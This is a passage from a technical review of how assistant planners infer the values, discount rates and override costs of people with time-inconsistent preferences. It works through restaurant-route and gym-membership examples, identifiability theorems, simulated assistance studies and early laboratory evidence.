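| Discount rate k | Values of v that produce the reversal |
|---|---|
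| 0.1 | 11.3 to 11.8 |
| 1 | 13.4 to 20.8 |
| 2 | 13.7 to 24.9 |

If v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, and the three discount rates are equally likely at the start, their probabilities after this one walk are about 3, 39 and 58 per cent. The stop is evidence of steep discounting because a steep discounter gives in over a wider range of values of v. An observer who was sure that v was 11.5 would draw the opposite conclusion, since only k = 0.1 fits. A wrong prior on what the person values can therefore lead to a wrong estimate of k.

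A false belief could also explain Beth's choice. She may have taken the longer walk to the café to avoid the doughnut shop, but if the noodle shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the café when she found the door locked. Evans and colleagues' model allows for both explanations. When it assigns a high probability to Beth believing that the noodle shop is open, it also assigns more probability to her valuing noodles highly.

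### Two doughnut visits out of three

In a third example, the same person makes three trips, stopping for doughnuts on two and taking the long way round to the café on the other. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the person prefers the café, although counting visits would suggest a preference for doughnuts.

The long walk accounts for the difference, because it makes sense for someone who prefers the café and expects to be tempted, but not for someone who prefers doughnuts. Under a model without time inconsistency, the person appears to prefer doughnuts and the café trip has to count as an error, so the model's predictions of what they will do next are very uncertain.

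The answer depends on how much noise the observer expects, because noise is the main competing explanation. Evans and colleagues report that the probability rises above 0.59 when their prior makes very noisy choices less likely. Because 0.59 is so close to one-half, it is best read as showing that two visits out of three are not enough to conclude that the person prefers doughnuts.

### Checks against human judges

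Evans and colleagues used drawings of walks, so they had no independent record of what the walkers valued. They instead compared the model with human judges, reasoning that people have everyday practice in working out what others want.

The first experiment had 120 subjects in two groups, one for Alice's walk and one for Beth's. The subjects had already seen two trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated, from 1 to 3, four explanations that Evans and colleagues had picked from the most frequent answers in a pilot study. Giving in to temptation got the highest ratings for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's. The other explanations included wanting variety, liking a long walk and preferring doughnuts.

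In the second experiment, 31 people explained a version of Alice's walk and 40 explained a version of Beth's in their own words, without the earlier trips or the assurance about the walker's knowledge. Mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking one doughnut branch better than the other, were more common explanations than temptation, and they also scored higher in the model. The same three of the four kinds of explanation were the most plausible in the model and among the subjects. A planner's situation with a new passenger is closer to this experiment than to the first, so the planner should take seriously the possibility that a passenger who stops for doughnuts didn't know the restaurant was open.

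In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and said which food the walker preferred. Evans and colleagues compare the 54 per cent who chose the café with the model's 0.59, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. They give a margin of 7 points, so even their own range includes an even split, and the usual 95 per cent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. The figures also measure different things, since 54 per cent is a share of people and 0.59 is the probability the model gives to the walker preferring the café. If every subject had agreed exactly with the model and named the more likely preference, all 50 would have chosen the café. The result does show that many people don't simply count visits.

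Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that an inference is correct, because the judges and the model could both be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is one of their priorities for further work.

### What a planner can learn from an override

A planner has an advantage over an observer because it can choose which proposal the person reacts to. Suppose that it knows the rewards in the restaurant example and considers two discount rates, 0.1 and 2, and three override costs, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8. All six pairs start out equally likely, and the person follows the override rule without error. Their reactions depend on whether the value gap exceeds c:

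| k | c | Direct route, at the fork | Detour, four steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | accept | override |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | accept | override |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.05 | override | override |
| 2 | 0.3 | override | accept |
| 2 | 0.8 | accept | accept |

If the planner proposes the direct route and the person turns off for doughnuts, then k is 2 and c is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. On the next trip, the planner proposes the detour, where the gap is 0.08. If the person accepts, c is 0.3 and the planner has found a route that works. If they override, c is 0.05, and the planner would have to propose the detour eight steps before the fork, where the gap is just under 0.05.

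If the person accepts the direct route at the fork, four pairs remain, and the probability of k = 2 falls from one-half to one-quarter. If the person then accepts the detour as well, c must be 0.8, but the planner can't determine k. That doesn't matter here, because a person with c = 0.8 will reach the vegan restaurant by the direct route whatever their k. Çelikok and colleagues similarly sort their simulated people into six classes by behavior, because the planner only needs to identify a person's class.

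An override can be evidence of patience or impatience, depending on what the planner proposed. If the planner had started with the detour and the person had overridden it, three pairs would have remained, two of them with k = 0.1.

An override also does not measure k. It establishes only that the gap is larger than c, and very different discount rates can produce the same gap. At the fork, for a proposal to continue on the direct route, the gap is:

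| k | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | 0 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The gap peaks at about 0.55, when k is about 2.4, and then falls. Very steep discounting shrinks the value of the doughnuts too, because they are still one step away, while the effort of overriding is immediate. So even if the planner knows that c is 0.3, an override is compatible with every k from about 1.2 to 8.6. An accepted proposal could come from a patient person or from someone with k = 10, who would prefer the doughnuts but not by enough to justify the effort of overriding.

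The planner can narrow the range by varying its proposals, since each reaction bounds a different gap. But if it doesn't know the rewards, no set of proposals will be enough to determine c, because doubling c and every reward also doubles every gap and leaves every override the same.

### Different values, identical behaviour

Not knowing the rewards has worse consequences than not knowing the scale. Carol and Dan, for example, are both naive, both have k = 1, and face the same gym decision. Carol has the rewards from the original example. Dan enjoys signing up for things, mildly dislikes exercise, and gets no benefit from it.

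| | Buy membership | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | −1 | −16 | +30 | 0 |
| Dan | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Carol therefore still values buying at +1 at the start and exercising at −1 after the purchase. Dan also values exercising at −1 after the purchase, because it brings him no later benefit. At the start, he values buying at +1 as well, because he plans to go straight home afterward rather than exercise, which would subtract 1/2. Going home is worth 0 to both of them at both points.

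Every choice open to Carol therefore has the same present value as it does for Dan. Both buy the membership and go home. If they choose noisily according to these values, with α = 1, both buy 73 per cent of the time and both then skip the session 73 per cent of the time. (In Evans and colleagues' version, where people also expect their own future noise, Dan's reward for buying would have to be 0.95 for the match to be exact.)

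A planner designed to help Carol and Dan would need to tell them apart. It might compare their options by the long-run criterion, which is the total reward of a path without the person's extra weight on the present. Buying and exercising gives Carol a total of 13, against −1 for buying and going home. For Dan, the totals are 0 and +1. By this criterion, the planner should get Carol to exercise and leave Dan alone.

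More data doesn't help distinguish Carol from Dan, because each action has the same probability for both and Bayesian updating never changes the odds between them. A planner that starts with 2:1 odds in favor of Carol will still have those odds after a thousand visits. Overrides don't help either, because if the planner proposes exercising, the gap is 1 for both people, and both will override if c is below 1.

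Carol and Dan are only two of the possibilities. For any reward e from the benefits, a reward of −1 − e/2 for exercising produces the same behaviour after the purchase, and some reward for buying makes the first choice match as well. By the long-run criterion, a member with these rewards should exercise if e is above 2 and go home if it is below, but the member behaves the same way in both cases.

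### How general the problem is

Skalse and Abate proved that this is the normal situation. Their results assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows the discount function, the amount of noise and the person's type. They also assume that the decision process always ends within a fixed number of steps.

Under those conditions, Skalse and Abate showed exactly what remains unknown about the rewards when the person is naive and chooses noisily. Two sets of rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if, in each state, switching from one set to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount, which can vary between states. They call this *naive potential shaping*, and they proved that for any choice of amounts, some set of rewards fits. For Carol and Dan, the amount is 0 in the two states where they have a choice and 30 in the state where they enjoy the benefits. Adding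 the same amount to every action in a state leaves the value gaps unchanged, so no machine-optimistic person's overrides can reveal the amount. A corresponding result holds for sophisticated people, but the paper leaves the exact characterization for resolute people open.

This ambiguity matters when a planner uses the inferred rewards with a different discount function, for example by observing a hyperbolic discounter and then applying the long-run criterion. Skalse and Abate proved that, whatever the true rewards are, there are others that produce the same observed behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting with factor λ. This holds when the person's weight at a delay of one step differs from λ and at least one state is *controllable*, meaning that the person's choice of action affects the chance of reaching it. Nearly every realistic decision meets the second condition.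 The result covers the gym example, since the long-run criterion has λ = 1 and a person with k = 1 has a one-step weight of 1/2.

Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with λ = 0.5 agree at one step, so this result does not cover that pair. Skalse and Abate have a weaker result that does. If two discount functions differ at any delay that could matter, the ambiguity changes the answer in at least one decision process, though perhaps not the one the planner faces.

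The theorems prove that misleading alternatives exist, but not that they are plausible. Few people enjoy paying a membership fee, so a sensible prior would make Dan unlikely. But then the conclusion that Carol should exercise comes from the prior, and the designer should be able to defend it without pointing to the data.

### When the planner does not know how the person plans

The ambiguity is worse for Evans and colleagues' observer, which has to infer the person's type and k as well as their values. Suppose Dan does not discount at all. Buying is still worth +1 to him at the start, and exercising is still worth −1 after the purchase. He behaves exactly as Carol does, so the observer can't tell whether the person it is watching keeps abandoning their plans or has never changed their mind.

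Armstrong and Mindermann made the general point in 2018 that many combinations of values and planning methods fit the same behaviour. Some of these combinations are absurd. For example, a person who loved exercise, hated signing up and always chose the option they valued least would also buy the membership and go home. Common sense rules out this explanation, but the behaviour alone can't.

Choosing the simplest explanation is not a safe way to decide between the alternatives. A consistent Dan is a simpler explanation than Carol because his behaviour needs no theory of temptation. An observer who always chose the simplest explanation would conclude that people who skip the gym don't want to go, and a planner relying on that conclusion would never offer to help them. The observer needs some assumption from outside the data, such as hyperbolic discounting, about how people fail to get what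 they want.

### How economists identify values and discounting

Economists met the same problem when they began estimating preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this work alongside its counterpart in machine learning. Its framework uses exponential discounting, so the question of whether people foresee their own reversals does not arise.

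They start from the same rule for noisy choice that Evans and colleagues use, in which the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is α times the difference in their values. For example, someone who skips the gym 73 per cent of the time and goes 27 per cent has a log ratio of about 1, which equals the value gap when α = 1. Noisy behaviour is therefore more informative about the gap than the error-free behaviour of Çelikok and colleagues' person, whose reactions only put bounds on it.

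The formula gives only the differences in value between actions in the same state, not their overall level. With A actions available in each of S states, behaviour provides S × (A − 1) independent probabilities, but there are S × A rewards to find. This leaves one piece of information missing per state, even if we know the discount factor and how the environment works. Rawat and Rust credit Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing that values can't be recovered without further restrictions.

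A common restriction is to treat the reward for one action in each state as known, often setting it to zero. In the gym example, this would mean giving zero to going home and to enjoying the benefits, which is the only action in its state. To match the observed frequencies, the rewards must then be −1 for exercising and +1 for buying, which are Dan's rewards. The convention would therefore lead us to conclude that Carol doesn't want to exercise, even though these rewards fit her behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind gives wrong rewards and may give wrong predictions about new situations.

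Researchers also often take the discount factor as given. Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord (2020) for a proof that behaviour can identify it under two conditions. People's beliefs about the consequences of their actions must match the real probabilities, and rewards must be suitably restricted. One natural restriction is that two situations offer the same immediate reward but different future prospects. If people act differently in them, the difference must come from how they weigh the future.

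Some uses of a model don't require a full answer. Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions are the same for all the sets of rewards that fit the data. For example, a planner whose only goal is to avoid being overridden at this gym can treat Carol and Dan alike. It needs to tell them apart if it has to judge what would be good for them, or if the gym changes its terms.

### What would tell Carol and Dan apart

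The restaurant planner avoids most of these difficulties because Çelikok and colleagues give it the rewards, and behaviour can reveal k when the rewards are known. If an observer knows Carol's rewards and sees her skip the session 73 per cent of the time, then with α = 1 exercising must be worth −1 to her. Her discount rate k must therefore be 1, the only value for which −16 + 30/(1 + k) = −1. If the observer doesn't know α, how often she buys a membership provides the second equation.

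For the gym, however, the planner is trying to find out the rewards. It could ask people whether they plan to exercise. At the time of purchase, Carol values exercising afterwards at +2, so she will say she intends to go. Dan values it at −1/2 and will say he doesn't. The planner could then tell Carol from Dan because she fails to carry out her intentions. This depends on honest answers, and some people in Dan's position would say they intended to exercise because it sounds better. A sophisticated Carol would also say she expected to stay at home, and would not buy the membership.

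Offering a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices, gives evidence that is harder to fake. Suppose the gym also sells, at the same price, a membership that binds the buyer to one session. A sophisticated Carol values it at +1 and the ordinary one at −1, so she takes it. Dan values it at 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 and prefers the ordinary one at +1. A naive Carol is indifferent, since she expects to exercise either way. If the gym adds an immediate reward of 0.1 to the binding membership, the naive Carol takes it too and Dan still refuses. Without that reward, the choice depends on foresight as well as values, so a refusal does not show that the person has no wish to exercise.

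A planner could also vary the delays. Suppose that the benefits can be made to arrive one, two, three or four steps after exercising, with nothing else changed and no further choices in between. If exercising costs x and the benefits are worth e, the value of exercising is e/(1 + k) − x at a delay of one step, e/(1 + 2k) − x at two, and so on. The frequency of exercising at each delay reveals these values, multiplied by the unknown α. Subtracting neighbouring values removes x, and dividing the differences by one another removes e and α:

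- The drop from one step to two, divided by the drop from two to three, is (1 + 3k)/(1 + k).
- The drop from two to three, divided by the drop from three to four, is (1 + 4k)/(1 + 2k).

With k = 1, these ratios are 2 and 5/3. Three delays are enough to find k if the person is known to discount hyperbolically. But an exponential discounter with λ = 0.5 also has a first ratio of 2, so a fourth delay is needed to tell the two apart. The exponential discounter's second ratio is still 2. Once k is known, we can use the size of the drops to work out e relative to x, and therefore whether exercising is worthwhile by the long-run criterion. For Dan, e is 0, so his behaviour doesn't change with the delay.

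Changing the environment generally works for the same reason. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Cao and colleagues (2021) that rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, by observing someone in two sufficiently different environments. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who used differences between people. If several people share the same rewards but plan over different horizons, their behaviour can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. This result depends heavily on the assumption of shared rewards. Carol and Dan don't meet that assumption because they have different rewards and the same k.

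### Recent work on foresight and learning

A single k may also be too simple, because how far ahead people look can depend on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used two real-time games to infer how far ahead people look. In one, 52 participants crossed a road with traffic, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a motorway.

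The method fits one set of rewards and several planners that share it. The planners differ in how many steps of reward they add up explicitly, from 2 to 10 in the crossing game and from 12 to 24 on the motorway, and each uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. Another component assigns a probability to each planner in each situation, chosen to make the participants' actions as likely as possible.

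In episodes not used to fit this model, its most probable action matched the participant's 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing game and 71.8 per cent on the motorway. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight matched 54.9 and 62.9 per cent of the time. Measures derived from the inferred foresight correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity.

This is good evidence that allowing for limited foresight improves prediction. It is weaker evidence about what the participants valued, because Kim and colleagues separate rewards from foresight by assuming the same rewards at every depth and fixing the discount factor at 0.99. The time scale is also much shorter than that of a diet or a gym membership, since 24 steps on the motorway last 4.8 seconds. The main lesson for the restaurant planner is that an override in heavy traffic may be poor evidence about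 the same passenger's k on a quiet street.

People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an observer can infer about such a person without assuming that their early choices are good. In one model, the person eventually does almost as well per step as if they had always taken the best action. The observer can then identify good actions by copying whatever the person did last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better those actions are than the others. In another model, the person's estimates of their rewards become accurate but their choices stay noisy. The observer can then recover the sizes of the rewards from how often the person takes each action, if the observer knows the amount of noise and the sum of all the rewards.

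Neither model fits a person whose preferences keep reversing. If someone goes to the doughnut shop every evening and regrets it every night, an observer that copies their last action will conclude that doughnuts are best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people who learn will end up choosing well, but a naive hyperbolic discounter can know what both meals are like and still turn off for doughnuts. During the first few trips, a planner has to allow for the possibility that the person is still learning and the possibility that they are discounting hyperbolically. A newcomer who stops for doughnuts may be trying them out, and will respond to a good meal at the vegan restaurant, while a regular who stops there may need the detour.

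## Simulations of planners with time-inconsistent partners

Çelikok and colleagues tested their planner in the restaurant grid on simulated people with different discount rates and override costs. The planner travelled with each person many times. With one group of steep discounters, it proposed the direct route, was overridden, and then switched to the detour. With the other groups, either there was no problem to fix or the planner could not fix it.

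### The set-up in the restaurant grid

The two meals have the same rewards as in the earlier examples, and every step subtracts 0.1. Without discounting, the vegan meal is worth 10 and the doughnuts 0 before step penalties, and the total penalty is 0.2 larger for the detour than for the direct route.

The person discounts hyperbolically, while the planner discounts exponentially with λ = 0.95. On arrival, the planner values the vegan meal at −10 + 0.95 × 20 = 9 and the doughnuts at 10 − 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. Çelikok and colleagues scored each trip by its undiscounted total, the long-run criterion. This score also ranks the vegan meal higher, so a trip counts as a success when the person ends up at the place the planner prefers.

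The planner started with 2,000 candidate pairs, combining 400 values of k with five values of c. Random simulated walks rarely find the restaurant, so the tree search rated unfinished walks by their distance from it. A planner can use this shortcut only if it already knows where the person wants to eat. Çelikok and colleagues ran each experiment with 19 random seeds.

### Which people the planner could help

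The outcomes depended on the person's discount rate and override cost:

| Discount rate | c up to 0.2 | c from 0.21 to 0.4 | c of 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| k of 0.5 or less | direct route | direct route | direct route |
| k of 2 or more | doughnut stop | detour, after early overrides | direct route |

People with a k of 0.5 or less take the direct route when they walk alone, so they never overrode the planner. People with a k of 2 or more stop for doughnuts when alone. If their c was also low, they overrode the planner at every disagreement, and it learned that the doughnut stop was the only route available.

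With c in the middle range, the planner proposed the direct route in the first episodes, and the person took over. In later episodes, after updating its beliefs, the planner proposed the detour, and the person did not intervene. This is a large improvement by the yardstick, because the detour's total is only 0.2 below the direct route's, while the doughnut stop's is nearly 10 below.

Çelikok and colleagues plotted returns for people with k = 7.5, including one with c = 0.01 and another with c = 0.21. The distances in the earlier worked example give the same pattern. At k = 7.5, the value gap is 0.33 for the direct route at the fork and 0.02 for a detour proposed four steps earlier. Someone with c = 0.01 rejects both, someone with c = 0.21 accepts only the detour, and someone with c = 0.4 accepts both.

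Among steep discounters, those who found overriding hardest had the best undiscounted scores. A person with k = 7.5 and c = 0.4 still wants the doughnuts as the car passes the shop, but not enough to take the wheel. By the undiscounted score this is a complete success, and a planner that had locked the doors would score the same.

The candidate list contained no k between 0.5 and 2, so the experiment did not cover mild hyperbolic discounters. The detour is much less useful for them. In the worked example, a person with k = 1 prefers the doughnuts at the fork by only 0.17, and puts the loss from a detour proposed four steps earlier at 0.15. The detour helps only if c lies between these values. With a higher c the person would accept the direct route anyway, and with a lower c they would reject both. For k = 2, the range is 0.08 to 0.54. Proposing the detour eight steps before the fork widens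 the range for k = 1 to between 0.09 and 0.17, which is still narrow.

The boundaries at 0.2 and 0.4 also depend on the street layout, the size of the rewards and the few candidate values of c, so a designer could not use them for a real car.

### Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

To predict overrides, the planner needs the person's Q-values for every candidate k. Standard methods for calculating Q-values assume exponential discounting, because then the value of the next state does not depend on how much time has passed. Çelikok and colleagues instead used a formula from *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019), which represents hyperbolic discounting as a mixture of exponentials. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had proposed a version of this idea in 2009.

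Each discount factor λ between 0 and 1 gets the weight

w(λ) = (1/k) λ^(1/k − 1).

The weights add up to 1 over the whole range. Averaging the exponential discount functions with these weights gives

∫₀¹ w(λ) λ^t dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt),

which is exactly the hyperbola. With k = 1, all the weights are equal, so a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values a reward as if averaging over every possible exponential discounter. A larger k shifts the weight towards the impatient ones.

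A plan's value is a sum of discounted rewards, so the same average works for whole plans. The gym plan of buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16λ + 30λ² to an exponential discounter. Averaging this over λ with equal weights gives −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, the value found earlier for k = 1.

Çelikok and colleagues went further and stated that the formula holds for *optimal* Q-values. They calculated the best policy separately for each λ in a grid and averaged the results. This is not generally correct, because each λ may have a different best policy and a person can follow only one. The average of the separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average, so it gives an upper bound on the hyperbolic value. The two are equal only when a single policy is best for essentially every λ.

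The gym example with k = 2 shows that the error can change a prediction. The plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/3 + 30/5 = −0.33 at the start, so the person does not buy. If the planner instead chooses the action after the purchase separately for each λ, it selects exercising when λ is above 8/15 and going home when λ is below it. The average value of buying is then +0.50, so the planner predicts that the person will buy. This average in effect describes someone who learns which exponential discounter they are just after paying and can then decide accordingly.

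The same error affects the predicted override in the restaurant example. Suppose again that k is 2 and the proposal at the fork is to continue towards the vegan restaurant. The true value of accepting is 0.79. But after one step past the shop, an exponential discounter with λ below 2/3 would rather turn back for the doughnuts, and including these detours raises the averaged value to 0.95. Entering the shop is still worth 1.33, because the person has no further choices once inside. The planner therefore calculates a value gap of 0.39 instead of 0.54, and would predict that someone with c = 0.45 accepts the proposal when they would actually override it.

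The result that the planner learned to use the detour still holds. Çelikok and colleagues seem to have calculated the simulated person's values the same way as the candidates', so the planner's predictions matched that person. But the simulated person only approximates a hyperbolic discounter, and the reported boundaries in k and c may be somewhat different for a true hyperbolic discounter. With such a person, the planner would also tend to underestimate gaps like the one at the fork.

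A grid this small allows an exact calculation. The planner can include the number of elapsed steps in the state and work backwards from the longest trip under consideration, multiplying each reward by the weight for its delay. One pass gives today's value of every plan from every street corner. Fedus and colleagues worked on deep reinforcement learning, where environments are usually too large for this, and describe their method as an approximation to hyperbolic discounting.

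### Gathering food with an overcautious partner

Çelikok and colleagues also tested their planner on a disagreement about probabilities, using the food-and-shelter task introduced by Dimitrakakis and colleagues. Food appears at random places and gives +1 when eaten. The shelter collapses with probability 0.1 per step. The pair loses 0.1 for every step the shelter stays down, and can rebuild it by going there. Any move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the pair in a random neighbouring square.

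The person overestimates the chance of failure by ε for straight moves and 2ε for diagonal ones. In the main experiment ε is 0.45, so the person believes that straight moves fail 55 per cent of the time and diagonal moves always fail. Çelikok and colleagues chose this value because it had produced the worst human performance in the earlier work. The person's override cost is 0.05, and the planner loses 0.2 each time the person overrides it.

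Unlike the earlier planner, which was given both ε and c, this one started with 1,200 candidate pairs (12 values of ε and 100 of c) and identified the person's model in about ten of the 100 steps. It then consistently earned more than the person acting alone, and more than a planner that ignored the person's mistake. The gain came from taking diagonal shortcuts in squares where the person thought a diagonal move would lose them so little that stopping it was not worth 0.05.

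When Çelikok and colleagues swapped the two models, the person was right about the moves and the planner overestimated the failures. A planner that ignored the person did very badly, because the person kept overriding it and it received a penalty of 0.2 each time. A planner that inferred the person's model soon proposed what the person would have done anyway, and came close to the person's performance. A third planner, which knew the person's model from the start, matched the person's performance.

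The swapped case supports a modest claim about teaching by override. Part of the planner's gain came from avoiding penalties, since the person's overrides already prevented the consequences of bad moves. The learning also spared the person the effort of overriding. But the planner never corrected its own model of the task, so it would have needed guidance again if someone more tolerant had replaced the person.

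In a supplementary run, both sides had the correct model. The planner that ignored the person still did worse than the others, because its tree search had too few simulations to find the best move every time. Overrides made up for some of those errors. This makes overrides harder to interpret outside a simulation, where the planner has no guarantee that its own proposal was good. If the search has produced a poor move and the planner assumes it was a good one, it will misattribute a sensible correction to the person's discount rate or beliefs.

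### Raising a person's patience for one step

The restaurant planner takes the person's discounting as fixed and changes the route. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) simulated an AI that changes the discounting instead. Their main example is a patient who has to keep up physical therapy for an injured shoulder. Each session is unpleasant, and the benefit comes only at the end.

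The AI can do nothing, make the next session less of a burden, or make the person temporarily more patient. For the last option, Nofshin and colleagues suggest "episodic future thinking", an exercise in which people imagine future events as if they were happening now. Each intervention carries a penalty and lasts for one step. The AI never proposes an action for the person, so the person has nothing to override.

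The simulated person discounts exponentially. Their problem is a discount factor that is too low for their goal, and Nofshin and colleagues leave hyperbolic discounting to future work. The model places the person on a chain of states leading to recovery. If each session reliably moves them one state along, the value of finishing from m sessions away is

gλ^m − b(1 − λ^m)/(1 − λ),

where g is the reward for recovering and b is the burden of a session. The person continues if this is more than giving up is worth.

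For illustration, let g be 10, b be 1 and λ be 0.5, and let giving up be worth nothing. In Nofshin and colleagues' simulations, the AI can raise the discount factor by 0.3 or reduce the burden by 0.4. The value of finishing is then:

| Sessions left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.25 | −1.63 |
| Discount factor raised to 0.8 | 7.00 | 4.60 | 2.68 | 1.14 | −0.08 |
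| Burden reduced to 0.6 | 4.40 | 1.60 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.85 |

The person needs no help with one or two sessions left, and neither intervention is enough with five left. With three or four left, the AI's help can change what the person does, and raising patience works earlier in the chain than reducing the burden does. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best AI policy for this model always divides the chain into these three regions, although the AI may not help in part of the middle one if the penalty for helping is too large. They also prove that a planner can use the chain in place of any more complicated model of a person that leads to the same division.

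Because each intervention wears off, the AI makes an exponential discounter time-inconsistent. With four sessions left and the discount factor raised to 0.8, a person who would otherwise never have begun values finishing at 1.14 and does a session, intending to do the rest. One step later the discount factor is back at 0.5, the person values finishing at −0.50, and they stop unless the AI intervenes again. The method therefore depends on repeated interventions keeping their effect. Nofshin and colleagues assume that they do, but acknowledge that people are known to get used to digital prompts.

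### How quickly the AI learned

Nofshin and colleagues ran 200 trials of 15 episodes, each with a different simulated person. The AI had to estimate the person's discount factor, rewards and response to interventions from the person's actions. It lost 50 points when the person dropped out, gained 1 when they reached the goal, and lost 1 for each intervention.

When the simulated people fit the chain model, the AI matched a fully informed planner in fewer episodes than any alternative. A standard method with no model of the person needed at least 100 episodes to beat random interventions, which is longer than a real patient would stay. These results exclude simulated people whom even the fully informed planner could not get to the goal, so they compare learning methods but do not estimate how many people such an AI could help.

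Nofshin and colleagues then made the people differ from the model in twelve ways. With small departures, the averages in their results table favour the chain model over the best of five alternatives in ten of the tests, although their text counts nine. Some results from the sixth episode, where less negative is better, are:

| Departure from the model | Size | Chain model | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
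| Discount factor varies at random | small | −7.75 | −15.83 |
| Discount factor varies at random | large | −20.70 | −21.19 |
| Person chooses noisily | small | −7.23 | −16.01 |
| Person chooses noisily | large | −24.27 | −23.39 |
| AI misjudges distance to the goal | small | −21.18 | −15.62 |
| AI misjudges distance to the goal | large | −35.80 | −24.52 |

The margins of error are about 2 to 4 points, so the chain model's advantage disappears when the discount factor or the choices vary widely. Misjudging how far the person is from the goal does more harm, and in that case the AI would have done better without the model. For physical therapy, this is a reason to measure a person's progress carefully before trying to measure how patient they are.

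### A procrastinator on the same chain

Of the tests by Nofshin and colleagues, those with a varying discount factor come closest to hyperbolic discounting, but the resemblance is weak. The discount factor varies randomly, which makes the person unpredictable, whereas a hyperbolic discounter changes their mind in a predictable direction as something unpleasant gets closer.

Suppose a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 has the same therapy rewards, and that skipping a session does no harm. With three sessions left, starting now is worth −1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 10/4 = 0.67, so the person thinks recovery is worth the effort. But starting one step later is worth −1/2 − 1/3 − 1/4 + 10/5 = 0.92, so they put it off. They make the same calculation at the next step and put it off again. With one or two sessions left, starting now is better than waiting.

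This person behaves exactly like the exponential discounter with λ = 0.5, who also continues with one or two sessions left and does nothing with three. An AI that fits an exponential model to the procrastinator's behavior can therefore match it perfectly and conclude that the procrastinator thinks the treatment is not worth it. An exponential discounter never procrastinates, because waiting one step multiplies the value of the whole plan by λ, so a plan worth doing is worth more now than later.

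The mistake might not matter for the interventions in the simulation. The procrastinator also starts once they are near enough to the goal, so the AI may still prompt them at roughly the right times. It would matter if the AI had other options, such as offering an appointment that binds the person to start at the next step. The procrastinator values that appointment at 0.92 and would accept it. The exponential discounter values it at half of −0.50, or −0.25, and would refuse, so an AI with the wrong model would have no reason to offer it.

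### When the model of the bias is wrong

Shah and colleagues had already used simulations to test whether a planner could avoid this by learning the bias from data, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, then used it to infer what those people valued. Learning the planning method sometimes gave better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network could only approximate planning, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit. They concluded that designers would need some assumptions about human biases for the foreseeable future.

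Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference*, measured the effect of getting those assumptions right or wrong. An observer that treated systematically biased people as only noisy could end up worse off than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. An observer with the correct model of the bias could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, because a biased person's mistakes depend on what they value.

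The restaurant planner worked under favourable conditions. Çelikok and colleagues gave it the right rewards and the right form of discounting, and the simulated person followed the override rule without error. The planner only had to identify two numbers from a list that covered every kind of behaviour in the experiment. Theory already predicts that Bayesian updating will do well under those conditions. The simulation adds evidence that an approximate search on an ordinary laptop can find the detour after a few overrides.

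Changing the person's type would be a harder test. Suppose the passenger is sophisticated, like Beth, with k = 2. Four steps before the fork, she expects the direct route to end in doughnuts, which are worth 0.14 to her at that point, while the detour is worth 0.43. If her c is below 0.29, she overrides the direct route and turns on to the detour herself. None of the 2,000 candidates would do that, because they are all naive and see no point in a longer walk. The planner would have to discard them all. Adding candidates with slightly different values of k and c would not help, because they would be naive too, so the planner would fail to learn from her even though her override showed the right route.

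None of these simulations involved a human participant. The override rule, the machine-optimistic person and the chain of therapy sessions are all assumptions about people, and simulations built on those assumptions can't show whether they are true. Nofshin and colleagues say they still need to test theirs with user studies. *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for AI Assistants*, a dissertation supervised by Kaski, includes a user study of a different kind of assistance, but offers only simulations and a theoretical result for an AI that infers a person's biases to improve their decisions.

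## Laboratory studies of how people discount and when they override

The simulated passengers discount hyperbolically and override whenever the value gap exceeds a fixed cost. Many experiments have tested the discounting assumption. People often choose as it predicts, but other things besides hyperbolic discounting can lead to the same choices. The nearest evidence on the override rule comes from experiments on how people treat advice from machines.

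### Reversals on paper and reversals over time

In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered 36 people choices between a smaller reward and a larger one that came later. As the delays to both rewards shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller one, as in the example of the $100 and the $110.

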